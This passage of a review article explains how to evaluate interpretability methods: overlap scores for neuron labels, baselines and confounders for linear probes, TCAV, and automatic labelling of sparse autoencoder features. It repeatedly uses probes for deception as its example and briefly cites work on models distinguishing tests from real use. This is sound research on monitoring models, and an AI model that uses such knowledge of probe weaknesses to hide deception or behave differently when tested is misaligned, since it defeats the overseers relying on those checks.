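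The studies differ in which score they use, where the marks come from, whether an entry stands for a whole input, a pixel or a token, and which dataset they use. Network dissection, for example, uses IoU, existing annotations and pixels. Showing raters a unit's strongest images amounts to measuring precision. Methods in which a language model predicts a unit's activations from its label also fit the scheme, with the predictions as the second list.

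Seeing the methods this way makes it possible to test the score separately from everything else. Oikarinen and colleagues start with a hypothetical neuron and six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, so its correct label is "pet". With the unit treated as the detector, which swaps their names for precision and recall, the candidate labels score as follows:

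| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only IoU scores the correct label, "pet", above all the others. "Pet" ties with "animal" on precision, because everything the neuron fires on is both a pet and an animal, and it ties with "dog" and "cat" on recall, because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat.

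### Removing and adding marks

The two sanity tests generalise this example. In the missing-labels test, a researcher deletes each of the concept's marks with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, the researcher adds marks to random inputs until the total has about doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. The altered sets of marks describe the unit less well than the correct set, so a good score should fall in both tests.

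Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units from eight combinations of models and data, covering images and text, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. They put every score on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001. A score passed if it fell by that much for over 90% of units in both tests, with real units and with simulated ones.

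To see why some scores fail, suppose that a perfect unit fires on exactly the 100 deceptive passages in a dataset of 10,000, with an activation of 1 on those and 0 elsewhere. Every score in this table is 1 with the correct marks:

| Score | With 50 marks removed | With 100 marks added | Result of the tests |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.70 | Passes |
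| Precision | 0.50 | 1.00 | Fails |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | Fails |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.75 | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | 0.995 | 0.50 | Fails |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 | Fails |

Precision and recall fail for the reasons that the pet example suggests. Adding marks never lowered precision for any of the real units. The failures of AUROC and mean activation difference are less obvious. Mean activation difference is the unit's average activation where the concept is present minus its average where it is absent. After half the marks are removed, the unit still fires on every marked passage, and the 50 unmarked passages on which it fires are far outnumbered by the 9,900 on which it is silent. Both scores therefore barely change, and the rarer the concept, the smaller the change. If one passage in a thousand were deceptive, AUROC would fall by only about 0.0003. Using the concept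 to detect the unit's firing, instead of the reverse, doesn't fix AUROC, because it then does poorly on labels that are too broad.

Rare concepts explain most of the failures. When a concept was present in at least a tenth of inputs, nearly all the scores detected the extra marks. But sparse autoencoder features fire rarely by design, so a score that works only for common concepts is a poor choice for them. In both tests, IoU falls by one half and F1 by one third, however rare the concept is.

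Five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off changes. Eleven failed and two were borderline. One of the borderline scores was the version of AUPRC that treats the unit as the detector, which performed poorly only on a concept present in about half of all inputs.

The conclusions held when Oikarinen and colleagues varied the number of marks they removed or added. They also replaced the random changes with real categories that were narrower or broader than the correct one. Some of the failing scores detected the broader categories more easily, but none of them passed.

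### Shortcuts that change the score

Some failures come from the choice of inputs. Marking thousands of inputs is expensive, so many studies use top-and-random sampling, where half the inputs are those that activate the unit most strongly and half are random. Correlation passed both tests on ordinary samples but failed the extra-labels test on top-and-random samples. In the deception example, the 100 added marks fall on 1% of passages, so a random half of 25 passages would contain any of them only about a quarter of the time. The other half contains only strong activations, so correlation behaves much like precision. Researchers can still oversample strong activations if they correct for it when calculating the score.

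Generated inputs create the opposite bias, in favour of labels that are too narrow. A researcher may use an image generator to make pictures that fit the label, then compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary images. Some of the ordinary images may also contain the concept without being annotated. To avoid penalising a unit for firing on those, researchers tend to choose AUROC or mean activation difference, which change little when annotations are missing. For the same reason, these scores barely penalise a label that is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all cats but is labelled "black cat", it will fire on every generated black cat and on few random images, so both scores will be very high.

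The practice continues in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which evaluates its neuron labels with AUROC and mean activation on generated images, though it adds a third score based on real ones. Combining methods would be safer. For example, raters could judge a sample of the unit's firings to estimate precision, and generated inputs could be used to estimate recall. Precision and recall together give F1, which passes both tests.

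### What a passing score leaves open

Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but depends on a unit's average activation. When they added 1 to every activation in one network, cosine similarity went from identifying the correct labels well to failing almost completely, while the other scores didn't change. The next layer could easily cancel that constant, so adding it doesn't affect what the units encode. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the average first.

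They also tested the scores on units whose correct labels they already knew, such as the output units of a classifier, by checking whether correct pairs of unit and label scored higher than incorrect pairs. A perfect result was 1. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and IoU and F1 at 0.81. Recall reached 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test, while precision reached only 0.67. So a score with a known bias can still be useful for choosing from a list of quite different labels. But Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that units inside the network may behave differently from output units.

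The two tests check whether a score falls when the marks get worse, but not how high it should be before anyone accepts the label. IoU passes both tests, yet the label "bullring" was accepted with an IoU of 0.05. The invented "deception" feature from earlier has an IoU of 0.36, nine times network dissection's threshold, even though three in five of its firings are false alarms.

The tests also don't show whether the dataset can separate the correct label from competing labels. They change marks at random, whereas "deception" and "text about deception" differ on particular passages, such as honest news reports about fraud. Suppose the feature's 120 false alarms are all passages of this kind, and the researcher uses a dataset without them. The feature then fires on 80 of the 100 deceptive passages and on nothing else. Its precision rises from 0.40 to 1 and its IoU from 0.36 to 0.80, though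 the feature hasn't changed.

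## What does a successful linear probe show?

To train a probe, researchers choose a concept and find the direction in a layer that best predicts it, whereas they use overlap scores to find a concept that matches a given unit. This makes probes attractive for concepts like deception, which may not correspond to any single neuron. But a probe can have thousands of adjustable weights, so a high score may have several explanations besides the one the researcher hopes for.

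### Training and testing a probe

The researcher collects passages marked for the concept, runs them through the network without changing its weights, and records one layer's activations **h**. A linear probe usually turns these into a probability that the concept is present:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses the weights **w** and the offset *b* to minimise

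$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \alpha\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$$

where *y*ᵢ is 1 if passage *i* contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The first part penalises confident mistakes, and the second keeps the weights small. Suppose a toy layer has activations 3 and 4, and the probe has weights 0.6 and 0.8 and an offset of −4. The sum is 1, so the probe gives a 73% probability of deception. The passage adds 0.31 to the total being averaged if it is deceptive and 1.31 if it is honest.

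*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula on activations from a sentence's last token and picks α with a separate development set. The final test has to use passages that were not used for training or for choosing α. In a layer of 4,000 neurons, a linear probe can almost always separate 4,000 training passages perfectly, even if their labels are random.

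High accuracy on new passages rules out that kind of luck and shows that a linear probe can decode the concept from the layer, at least on similar passages. It doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The probe's weights may also point in a different direction from the one that stores the concept, as they did in the earlier example where a probe had to cancel a second concept's contribution.

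### From a layer to a neuron

An ordinary probe reads every neuron in a layer, so its success is evidence that the layer carries the concept but only weak evidence about any single neuron. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, narrowed the claim by limiting each probe to at most *k* neurons. They tested over 100 concepts on seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One of their methods keeps the neurons whose average activation differs most between inputs with and without the concept, then repeatedly retrains the probe and drops the neurons with the smallest weights. With *k* = 1, only one neuron remains, and researchers can check its precision and recall as they would for any other unit.

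Some concepts, such as French text and code in the Go programming language, had a neuron that fired almost only in the right context. For compound words such as "social security", many neurons picked out the compound almost perfectly in the probing dataset but fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases in a wider collection of text. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. The three neurons therefore represented the concept together, and none of them should be labelled a "social security" neuron on its own.

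Gurnee and colleagues warn that if one neuron predicts a concept poorly and three together predict it well, the concept may combine simpler concepts, so the result is not enough to infer superposition. For example, a network could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football.

Sampling can also make a single neuron look more selective than it is. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but those titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section titles. For example, suppose a neuron fires on every title token and on 1% of other tokens. Its precision is 99% in a dataset with equal numbers of each, but 50% in ordinary text with 100 other tokens for every title token.

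### Training the probe on arbitrary labels

A probe may succeed by learning the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that could learn to match the activations for "walk" with the tag "verb" without using any grammatical information in them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. A word kept its tag in every sentence, so "walk" might always be an adjective. Grammar is no help with such tags, and a probe can only recognise the word and memorise its tag. They trained the same kind of probe on both sets of tags and defined its selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. (This is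 a property of a probe, separate from the selectivity of a unit for a concept.)

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

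The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons can also memorise most of the random tags. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 neurons barely reduces its accuracy on the real tags and makes it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training and was the most popular way of restraining probes, did not help with this task.

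The same design works for deception. Suppose the passages come from 50 authors, most of whom are either usually deceptive or usually honest. A probe could then score well by recognising each author's style. To check, a researcher gives each author a random label, applies it to all of that author's passages, and trains a control probe to predict it. If the real probe is 90% accurate on new passages by the same authors and the control probe is 85% accurate, selectivity is only 5 points, and recognising authors could explain most of the result. If the control probe is 52% accurate, selectivity is 38 points, and that explanation is much weaker.

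However, selectivity measures what a probe can memorise, which isn't necessarily how it solved the real task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, also object to penalising memorisation, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. One explanation is that the activations identify the word, so accuracy on random tags depends partly on the activations, when it was supposed to test only the probe.

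### Probing an untrained network

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the network with one that has random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained layer on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word before the network considers context. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy on the untrained layer and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. A probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the untrained layer, at 97.1% against 97.0%. Accuracy alone therefore gives little evidence that training added information about parts of speech. The linear probe's selectivity differed more, at 20.6 on the untrained layer and 31.4 on the trained one, which suggests that the probe on the untrained layer relied more on recognising words.

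A probe can learn to recover much of the information in a network's input even when the network's weights are random, because random weights scramble the input without necessarily destroying that information.

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, show how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a probe's score. Their probes predicted the contents of beakers from the activations of two language models, BART and T5, after instructions to pour, mix or drain coloured liquids. The probes got about 75% of beakers right, compared with 64.9% for probes on randomly initialised models and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. The evidence for a learned representation is therefore the gap of about 10 points between the trained and random models. It is more convincing on the harder measure of getting every beaker right at once,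 where the trained models scored 7.6% and 14.3% and the random ones 0.4%.

If a probe does clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, the input, the architecture and the probe can't alone explain its accuracy. The gap doesn't show which of the many things learned in training made the difference. If training taught the network to recognise crime stories, a "deception" probe might beat the untrained baseline for that reason alone.

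### How hard is the concept to extract?

Accuracy doesn't measure how much data or how complex a probe was needed to reach it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that accounts for both. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. This is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9 and 6.6 bits at 0.01.

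Bob also needs the probe. In the "online" version, Alice sends a first block of *n* labels without any probe, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If there are *B* blocks in all, the total is

$$L = n\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B} C_j$$

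where *C*ⱼ is the cost in bits of sending the labels in block *j* with a probe trained on all the blocks before it. A concept that is easy to learn from a few examples gives a short code. A second version, variational coding, counts the cost of sending the probe's weights directly, and the two gave similar results.

Code length can give a different result from accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, which takes no account of context, a probe was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the online code was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). Of ten probe designs tested on this layer, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave shorter codes for the real tags. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy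 was 97.8% on a trained layer and 95.7% on an untrained one, but the untrained layer's code was about 50% longer.

Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). It deals well with memorisation because memorising labels lengthens the code. But a short code means only that *something* in the activations predicts the label easily.

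Pimentel and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty. A network computes its activations *R* from a sentence *S*, so they cannot contain more information about a property *T* than the sentence does. If every sentence also produces different activations, as is very likely, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them, and the two amounts are equal:

$$I(T;R) = I(T;S)$$

When a probe is used to estimate information, it makes no sense to ask how much information the network has added. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the best probe for this purpose is the most accurate one, however complex, and that a perfect probe would reveal facts only about language, not about the network. They suggest instead studying how easily the information can be extracted.

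Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same embedding in every sentence. In English, a word's grammatical relation to another word had 4.48 bits of uncertainty. Probes reduced this to 1.00 bit using fastText and 0.45 using BERT. The difference is about 12% of the original uncertainty, the largest gain in the eleven languages tested. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five of the eleven, although in theory it can never do worse. It did worse in some languages because the probes were trained on limited data, which is an example of ease of extraction mattering in practice.

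The theorem also affects how to state a claim that deception is decodable. As defined earlier, deception is decodable if a classifier given the activations beats one without them. But a text-only classifier with unlimited computation would never lose, because it could simulate the whole network. The claim is therefore meaningful only if it states the limits on both classifiers. For example, someone could test whether a linear probe on layer 12 beats a small text classifier trained on the same passages.

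### Concepts that travel together

None of these baselines controls for a confounder, meaning another concept that tends to occur with the one under study. Suppose that most of the deceptive passages in a dataset are about crime and most of the honest ones aren't. A probe trained to detect deception might detect only crime. It would still do badly on randomly assigned labels, beat an untrained network that doesn't separate crime stories from others, and have a short code, so it would pass every test described so far. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, which is too generous because a probe that detects a confounder can also be highly selective.

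In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe for deception may still rely on crime even if the activations contain a perfect signal for deception. Their result concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. Logistic probes tend towards the same solution on separable data if trained long enough without a penalty on the weights.

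A layer of two neurons is enough to show why. The first neuron is positive for deceptive passages and negative for honest ones, without exception. The second is positive for crime and negative for other topics. The training set has four kinds of passage:

| Passage | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deceptive, about crime | 1 | 1 |
| Deceptive, other topic | 3 | −1 |
| Honest, other topic | −1 | −1 |
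| Honest, about crime | −3 | 1 |

The first neuron alone classifies every training example correctly, with a margin of 1. Weighting both neurons equally doesn't improve training accuracy, but it increases the margin to about 1.41, so training selects the equal weighting. On a deceptive business email with activations 1 and −2, the probe adds the two activations, gets −1, and classifies the email as honest, even though the first neuron is a perfect signal and still gives the right answer.

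Kumar and colleagues also found that a probe can succeed even when the network doesn't encode the concept. They trained a network to recognise contradictions between sentences, using only examples without negation words such as "never". When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the probes' data, probes for negation scored about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation, though the network was the same. If the two agree in 80% of examples, a probe can be 80% accurate by detecting only contradiction.

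The obvious check is to score the probe on the cases that break the correlation, such as honest passages about crime and deceptive passages about other things. Kumar and colleagues compare its accuracy there with that of a "clean" probe, trained where the confounder doesn't vary:

$$\text{spuriousness} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the probe}}{\text{accuracy of the clean probe}}\right|$$

If the probe gets 60% of these cases right and the clean probe gets 90%, the score is 0.33. This score seems more informative than any of the random baselines, but it works only for confounders that someone has thought of and marked.

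The choice of negative examples matters for the same reason. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, the probe may have found a unit that responds to any person. If they are the names of other people, it may have found a unit that responds to anything political, including the name of a party. The dataset therefore needs both kinds of negative example.

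### A built-in significance test

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an early method from research on image classifiers that included a test against chance. A researcher collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on them from its activations on random pictures. The classifier's weights give a direction for stripes. The TCAV score for zebras is the share of zebra pictures for which a tiny step along that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra".

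Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, using different random pictures as negative examples each time. They kept a concept only if a *t*-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5, with a correction for testing two hypotheses. The test removed, for example, a spuriously high score for the concept "dotted" in zebras.

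The researchers also tested TCAV in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. They then tested the networks without captions to see how much each had relied on the picture. TCAV scores for the cab and cucumber classes closely matched the results of this test.

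The significance test is still a weak filter, because with 500 runs even a tiny effect can pass. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The runs also reuse the same concept pictures. If all the striped objects were photographed on grass, the direction could partly represent grass in every run, and the test would reliably detect it. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which concerns deliberate attacks on such tools, describes a variant that compares the concept's score with scores for random images. That is a better baseline than a fixed 0.5, but the direction could still partly represent grass.

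### Baselines and generalisation in recent work

ELMo and BERT are tiny by today's standards, but researchers have since adapted the controls to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to probes that predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early steps work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a step's position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves this shortcut but removes any other link between activations and labels. This is a strong control because it tests a specific rival explanation. The real probes beat it by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, where AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random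 negative one.

Other baselines rule out much less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares directions that separate tests from real use, with an AUROC of at least 0.7, against random directions, which stayed near 0.5 in six models. But random directions must average about 0.5 on any data, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3. The spread of the random scores is more useful. They were tightly bunched, so a typical direction doesn't separate the two sets. The trained direction could still be responding to a difference in topic or style. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) shuffles activations among all the examples as its baseline, which also rules out chance but not confounders.

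A negative control can be a more demanding test. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains probes to predict a rhyming word from activations at the end of the previous line. Success might be a sign of planning, but activations might also reveal future words in any text. To check this, the paper applies similar probes to general text. Eight tokens ahead, their accuracy is no longer distinguishable from that of a baseline that uses only word frequencies.

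Probes often generalise poorly to new kinds of data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for learners' language proficiency performed 37.9% worse on data from a different source, apparently because they relied on language and topic. More training data may not help much. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) trained probes of a model's uncertainty on two and four times as much data and found small gains on familiar data and less consistent gains on unfamiliar data. Probes on a middle layer were more robust than probes on the last layer. Anyone training a probe for lying should expect the same problem, and should test the probe on lies from a different setting and about different subjects before trusting its label.

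## When does an automatic explanation describe a unit correctly?

A probe starts from a concept that a researcher has already chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features have to be labeled after they are found. There may be millions of them, too many for people to read, so language models now write and score most of the labels. No person checks the result for most features, so confidence in a label depends largely on what its score measures.

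### Three models and a correlation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern that later work follows. They labelled 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and pick out the excerpts on which a neuron is most active. A second model, GPT-4, reads them along with the activation at each token and writes a short label.
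2. Give GPT-4 the label and some text, without the real activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation at each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the label's score, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the activations predicted from its label are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the predictions miss the activation on the last token. Strong activations dominate the score, so a label can miss weak ones and still score well.

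Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding score, described in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). They replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This took too much compute to use widely, so most of the published scores are correlations.

OpenAI's summary of the same title reports that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, or roughly one neuron in 300, and that the "vast majority" scored poorly. Most of the neurons with good scores were not very interesting. The average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Bills and colleagues then searched that layer for directions that were easy to label, and those averaged 0.718. This suggests that scores were low partly because the labels were for single neurons, but the search maximised the same score, so a high average was to be expected.

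These results are dated, because explainer models have improved and researchers now mostly label sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. But the basic design is still in use and still has several of its original weaknesses.

### Detection and fuzzing

A sparse autoencoder feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label mainly has to indicate whether the feature fires at all. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a label as a classifier that should separate text that activates the feature from text that doesn't. Two of the paper's tests have become common.

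In detection, a scorer model takes the label and some short passages and predicts which passages will make the feature fire. One label in the paper begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and also mentions returns and reversals. Given this label, the scorer should pick a passage containing "We needed to go back" but not one containing "baritone Christopher Dylan".

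In fuzzing, the researcher also marks some tokens in each passage, and the scorer judges whether they are the ones on which the feature fires. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI, the research group behind both tests, gives the example of a feature that fires on idioms. Given the label "idioms" and the passage "he was over the moon to find", the scorer can tell that marks around "over the moon" are correct and marks around "he was" are wrong. The label "good news" might lead the scorer to accept the passage in detection, but it would be less help in judging the marks. Conversely, a label that names the right tokens but the wrong context may do well in fuzzing and badly in detection.

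Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, with Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature. Predicting every activation, as Bills and colleagues did, costs at least $3,600. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 labels. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with activation-prediction scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

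### How a wrong label gets a high score

Showing the explainer only a feature's strongest examples produces labels that are too narrow. Paulo and colleagues compared such labels with ones written from examples across the whole range of activations. The first kind were more concise and better at ruling out passages on which the feature was silent, but they missed more of its weaker firings. The researchers could see this because they tested every label on ten examples from each tenth of the activation range. If they had tested only on the strongest examples, the narrow labels would have looked fine. (Sampling evenly across the range has its own risk, which is a label so broad that it means very little.)

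Labels that are too broad pass for a different reason. EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer labels it "the word 'stop'". In a detection test, the scorer accepts every passage on which the feature fires, because they all contain the word, and correctly rejects nearly all the random passages, because very few of them do. The label gets an almost perfect score unless the test includes passages that use "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it, such as one about a bus stop.

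As with the "buffet" neuron, a low false-positive rate isn't enough when the target is rare. If a feature fires on one passage in 10,000, a scorer that wrongly accepts 5% of the other passages will accept about 500 of them for every passage on which the feature fires.

Bills and colleagues relied on the top-and-random sampling described earlier, and Huang and colleagues show how much it can hide. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten excerpts: five of the strongest and five at random. The strongest all contain "2000", so the label's error shows up only if a random excerpt happens to contain "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the error is

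$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The label could therefore get a perfect score 99.5% of the time, even though half of it is wrong.

A label may also do well because the researcher tests it on the text that suggested it. If a feature's top 20 passages happen to be courtroom scenes, an explainer may write "perjury", and the same 20 passages will seem to confirm it. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using separate data to write labels and to test them. This helps less if the researcher again selects only the passages that activate the feature most strongly from the same collection, because those may be courtroom scenes too.

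### Testing by prediction and by intervention

Huang and colleagues re-examined the highest-scoring labels from the GPT-2 XL project, sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. To find misses, they had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, put each one in a sentence, and checked whether the neuron fired. To find false alarms, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the label.

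Treating each neuron as a detector for the concept in its label gave an average precision of 0.50 and an average recall of 0.64. About half of the sampled firings didn't fit the label, and the neurons didn't fire on about a third of the examples that fit it. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday and on one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons, so the labels were far from meaningless. But among these 300, a label's original score did not predict its F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

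A linear probe that predicted each label's concept from 16 neurons with similar labels raised F1 to 0.73. A probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so choosing neurons by their labels added only 0.04.

In their second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the model uses the neurons for the concept in the label. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" correctly. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the activations they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, using groups of neurons whose labels mentioned the concept.

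On most tasks, with numbers the exception, changing the neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out had about as much effect as changing random ones. Neurons chosen directly by how well their activations matched the concept's tokens had a much larger effect, so the layers contained relevant neurons, but the labels were a poor way to find them. Even with these neurons, hundreds had to be changed together, and Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

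Selectivity and use are separate claims, so only the first test counts against the labels as descriptions of when neurons fire.

Some labels were too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the labels in the project contained the phrase "related to". Others named a broad concept and then a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether a neuron with that label should respond to question marks, so a generous scorer could count either result as a success.

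### Making new inputs from the label

If a label is correct, it should be possible to use the label alone to produce new inputs that activate the unit. EleutherAI tested this by having a language model write ten passages for each of 300 labels. For a significant fraction of the labels, the passages failed to activate the feature. Either the label left out necessary context, or the model was bad at writing passages that matched it.

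In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use generated images to test labels for neurons in image classifiers. Their method groups the images that activate a neuron most strongly, finds candidate labels for each group, and generates new images from each label. It then measures the share of these new images on which the neuron is more active than on 99% of ordinary images. Neuron 162 in a ResNet-18 classifier had two candidate labels. It passed the threshold on 98% of the images generated for "curly dense coat" but on only 26% of those for "small round beards", so the second label looks wrong, even though it also came from images that strongly activated the neuron.

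The rejection is reasonable, though 26% is still far above the 1% that ordinary images would give. Images generated from an unrelated prompt would be a better baseline. The cut-off is also odd, because the method discards labels that score below the average label, so whether a label is kept depends partly on how the others score.

In their headline result, Ji and colleagues report that their labels activate the right neurons about 1.5 times as often as those of the best earlier method (86% against 58% on one network). But they calculated the 86% after discarding the labels that did badly on this same measure. Without that step, the figure was 73%, about 1.3 times the earlier method's.

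Generated inputs also favour overly narrow labels (see the section on overlap). Another problem is that the generator may produce unsuitable images. The average rate was 75% on a network trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84% on one trained on ordinary scenes, and the pictures generated for the satellite network looked quite unlike real aerial views.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, whose automatic labels are also public. Some labels matched their features' behaviour well. The feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

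Another feature, labeled "references to coffee", fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and asked the model to continue a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labeled "Morocco" also fires on "morsel" and "morals", and one labeled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fires on a photographer's exposure settings. Each label fits many of its feature's firings, but a few well-chosen counterexamples are enough to refute it.

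One of the worst labels is "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". The feature with this label is active on nearly 97% of all tokens, so a simple count of its activations would have shown that the label was wrong.

Labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. Five features in the same layer have labels about coffee, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly on only two of the five lists. The wine-and-coffee feature did not activate on the word "coffee" alone but did activate on "cup of poison", so it seems to respond to the phrase around the drink.

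Steering, which here means multiplying a feature's activity to change the model's behaviour, also produced unexpected results. A slight increase in a tennis feature's activity changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. Strengthening a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin, rather than a pigeon, as an example of a bird at all three strengths that Ronge and colleagues report.

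The study shows that such failures are easy to find and that readers can't detect them from a label's wording. Its examples were hand-picked, so we can't use them to estimate how common the failures are.

### What triggers a unit and what the unit does

The explainer wrote the pigeon feature's label from text on which the feature fires, so the label is a claim about input. A feature could fire reliably on pigeons and still have some other effect on the output. Ronge and colleagues call a feature interpretable only if it matches its label on both input and output. That standard is sensible for steering, but a label written from input text can't support a claim about output.

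OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter or might be counting sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" is correct in both cases, but it doesn't identify which function the neuron has.

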